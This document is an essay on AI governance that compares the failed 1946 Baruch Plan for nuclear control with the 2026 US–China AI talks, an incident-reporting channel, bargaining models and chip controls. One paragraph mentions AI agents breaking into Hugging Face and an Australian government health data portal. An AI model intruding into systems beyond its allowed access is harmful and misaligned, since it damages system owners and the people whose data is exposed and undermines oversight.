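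The authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. Forethought's idea of putting half of a joint AI project's data centres outside the United States serves the same purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

The United States would have kept making bombs until the authority existed, then handed over its bombs, material and plants in phases.

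Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, made the plan tougher before he presented it on 14 June 1946. He opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
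| Control of materials | The UN authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants. | The authority runs only the dangerous plants. Private companies mine and refine. | States keep their materials and promise not to make or use atomic weapons. |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In phases, once the authority exists | Late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
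| Punishment | Little emphasis on immediate punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws. |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies to everything. |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was a serious problem for the Soviet Union. The Soviets would first have had to let foreigners survey their resources, which would have revealed secret information while the United States revealed nothing comparable. The United States could then have stopped the process and kept its bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Gromyko Plan reversed the risk, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs within months and relied on the Soviet government to punish Soviet violations.

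The two sides also argued about the formal veto. Baruch wanted to abolish it so that no violator could block its own punishment. But the Soviet Union had few allies at the UN, and without a veto a majority of other countries could have authorised an attack on it. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch spent his effort on the wrong issue, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been the threat of war, which didn't depend on a vote.

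By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost any hope that the negotiations would succeed. The American and Soviet governments kept negotiating partly for propaganda, and the Soviets also hoped to learn more about the American programme. In December the commission voted 10 to 0 for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

Neither country stopped its atomic programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so the monopoly that the United States had carefully protected lasted only about three more years.

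Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. A fairer sequence of concessions might not have saved the plan, but it would have removed one good reason to reject it. If the parties exchange concessions in ten equal steps, the one that goes first risks only a tenth of what it is giving up.

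### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most encouraging lesson is that governments can take radical proposals seriously. The United States officially proposed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world less than a year after using it. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the influence of the scientists who had built it. They also found that much of the support was cautious or cynical, and that officials improvised with poor information and were partly guided by domestic politics.

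Several differences would make an agreement on AI harder:

- Companies build AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. A government that limited AI would have to restrain some of its richest companies.
- AI already has enormous economic value, so a limit would cost more.
- Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but the danger of losing control of AI depends more on theory.
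- Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more add little. There is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

Other differences from 1946 would make an agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew much more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests conflicted less. The technological gap is also much smaller. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up in 1946, while Chinese companies are perhaps six months behind American ones and could offer real restraint in return for American restraint.

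Zaidi and Dafoe also thought AI was more open than nuclear technology. That is less true of the leading American companies now, since they keep their best methods secret. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case and could have turned out differently.

### The summits of 2026

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials saw the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. A government can therefore want safety talks without wanting to limit AI.

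When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

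The channel is meant for incidents like those in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If American agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might think it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it isn't clear how Washington would convince Beijing otherwise.

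Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly hear about anything that affects the systems controlling nuclear weapons. A channel like this could prevent an unintended war. But it wouldn't require either country to build AI more slowly, and it would work only if a frightened government believed what its rival told it.

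Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, for about an hour. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he described the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", Reuters reported.

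No written statement from the talks included this understanding, so it is hard to know what either side promised. "Major" could cover a nuclear strike, a drone swarm or a cyberattack. A person might count as "involved" after spending two seconds approving whatever the AI recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

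Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed to a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, so the leaders could have put something about AI in writing. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, but does not mention AI.

At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. But he also said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The two positions are compatible if each country chooses its own guardrails, as each company does under the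 voluntary White House accord, but they leave little room for a treaty with foreign inspectors.

Beijing sounds more cooperative. Its account of the Shenzhen meeting called for greater coordination to manage the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But coordination need not mean slowing down, and China's behaviour gives little reason to expect it to offer that. China is building its own AI chips and objects strongly to limits on buying or renting American ones. Because it is behind, it could stay behind if both countries slowed down on equal terms.

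Some contact continued after Shenzhen. Military officials from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They have also been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree.

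Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend. They will have to divide their attention between AI, unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

### Why the leader and the follower both hold back

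Bessent argues that American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. A state that thinks this way sees a limit on AI as a loss of security. In the bargaining models, doubting that a race is dangerous can be a reason to refuse a deal, but being ahead isn't in itself a reason. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests that he doubts the danger.

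China may be confident too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Disagreement about who will come out ahead wouldn't prevent an agreement by itself, but it could if both sides also thought the danger was low.

Suppose the United States thinks it has an 85% chance of winning and China thinks it has a 40% chance. Suppose also that a deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier bargaining example.

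| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Share the United States needs | Share China needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 29% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 38% | 118% |

If both believe the risk of a race is 30%, they can still make a deal, but if they believe it is 10%, no division will satisfy them, even though a race would still be twice as dangerous. The figures are invented, but they show how moderate overconfidence and moderate doubt about the danger can together prevent a deal that neither would prevent alone.

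The follower also worries that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who found that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. They argue that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China has likewise consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

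China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Davidson's hardware freeze would keep it at that share, and the MIRI draft would hold back its chip industry. These limits may make an agreement safer, but they also make it look to Beijing more like the Baruch Plan. Plan A would narrow the gap between the two countries, so it would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

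Declaring chips could cause the same trouble as Baruch's survey. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought in about a third of China's AI compute. If China declared all of it before getting anything in return, American officials would learn which chips their export controls had missed and might work out how. China would probably want an amnesty and a promise of legal chip sales first. The United States would then have to reward smuggling, which would be unpopular.

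Chip controls already make it harder for each side to trust the other. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Trump administration announced new measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but Chinese officials have some reason to doubt him when their country's companies can't buy the best chips.

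These controls could also let the United States offer China better chips in return for inspections, as both the MIRI draft and Plan A would in different ways. But China will have less reason to accept as its own chips improve. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the delay, Washington still has several years to make such an offer.

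Domestic politics makes concessions risky for both leaders. In November the head of Nvidia resigned amid reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and returned eleven days later with Trump's support, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University worried that the scandal and renewed hostility to China in Washington could damage relations. Republicans had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and selling more crops to China would help Trump in farming states much more than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would. Xi doesn't face voters, but he too would find it hard to justify accepting permanent inferiority.

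There is some pressure in the opposite direction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If more voters and politicians agreed with her, refusing a deal could become riskier than making one.

### Could the two governments still agree?

Both countries would suffer if an AI agent shut down hospitals or someone used AI to make a biological weapon. They can cooperate on such dangers without settling who should lead, which is probably why the incident channel was the easiest to agree on. Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks.

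States would need stronger motives to limit development. The AI Futures Project thinks an enforced tie would suit China if China was losing the race, which is plausible. But if China still expects to catch up, it needs a tie less, and if it falls far behind, the United States has less reason to offer one. The best time for a deal might be when China has begun to doubt that it can win and the United States has begun to doubt that it can control what it is building, but nobody can plan when that will happen.

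A crisis might bring about an agreement. Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and he wants governments to study in advance how such errors could start or escalate a war. The early nuclear age partly supports him. Fear of the bomb turned ideas that would once have seemed absurd into American policy, but by the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the administration had given up hope of an agreement. Even on an optimistic estimate, the equipment for monitoring AI chips would take one or two years to prepare, so if governments wait for a disaster before they start, the political opportunity could be gone before the inspectors are ready.

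A crisis could also make agreement harder. If people in one country died because of the other's AI, its government might retaliate or speed up its own AI development instead of negotiating.

Some campaigners think a treaty is already within reach. Rufo Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants to persuade Trump's advisers that a deal with Xi would secure Trump's legacy. He cites polling that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty and notes that Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. But Guerreschi is raising money for the campaign, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, and voters might be less supportive if the poll mentioned Chinese inspectors. His stronger point is that Trump and Xi could make the decision themselves, and Trump likes making deals. The coalition's name may not help in Beijing, though, because the Baruch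 Plan asked the Soviet Union to accept international controls before the United States gave up its nuclear weapons.

Most of the specialists who spoke to reporters about the 2026 talks expected much less. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the realistic aim was to start discussing how each side sees the risks. They are probably right about the next year or two, but their forecasts depend on how the two governments see AI now, and the history of 1945 shows that such views can change within months.

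Smaller agreements may be the way to begin. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on the Baruch Plan, suggests that limited, well-targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one body with a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, began work in 1957. By then both superpowers had the hydrogen bomb and neither could disarm the other, so controls were still useful even though they came eleven years after his plan. But if the first superhuman AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, the other side may have nothing left to bargain with by the time such controls arrive.
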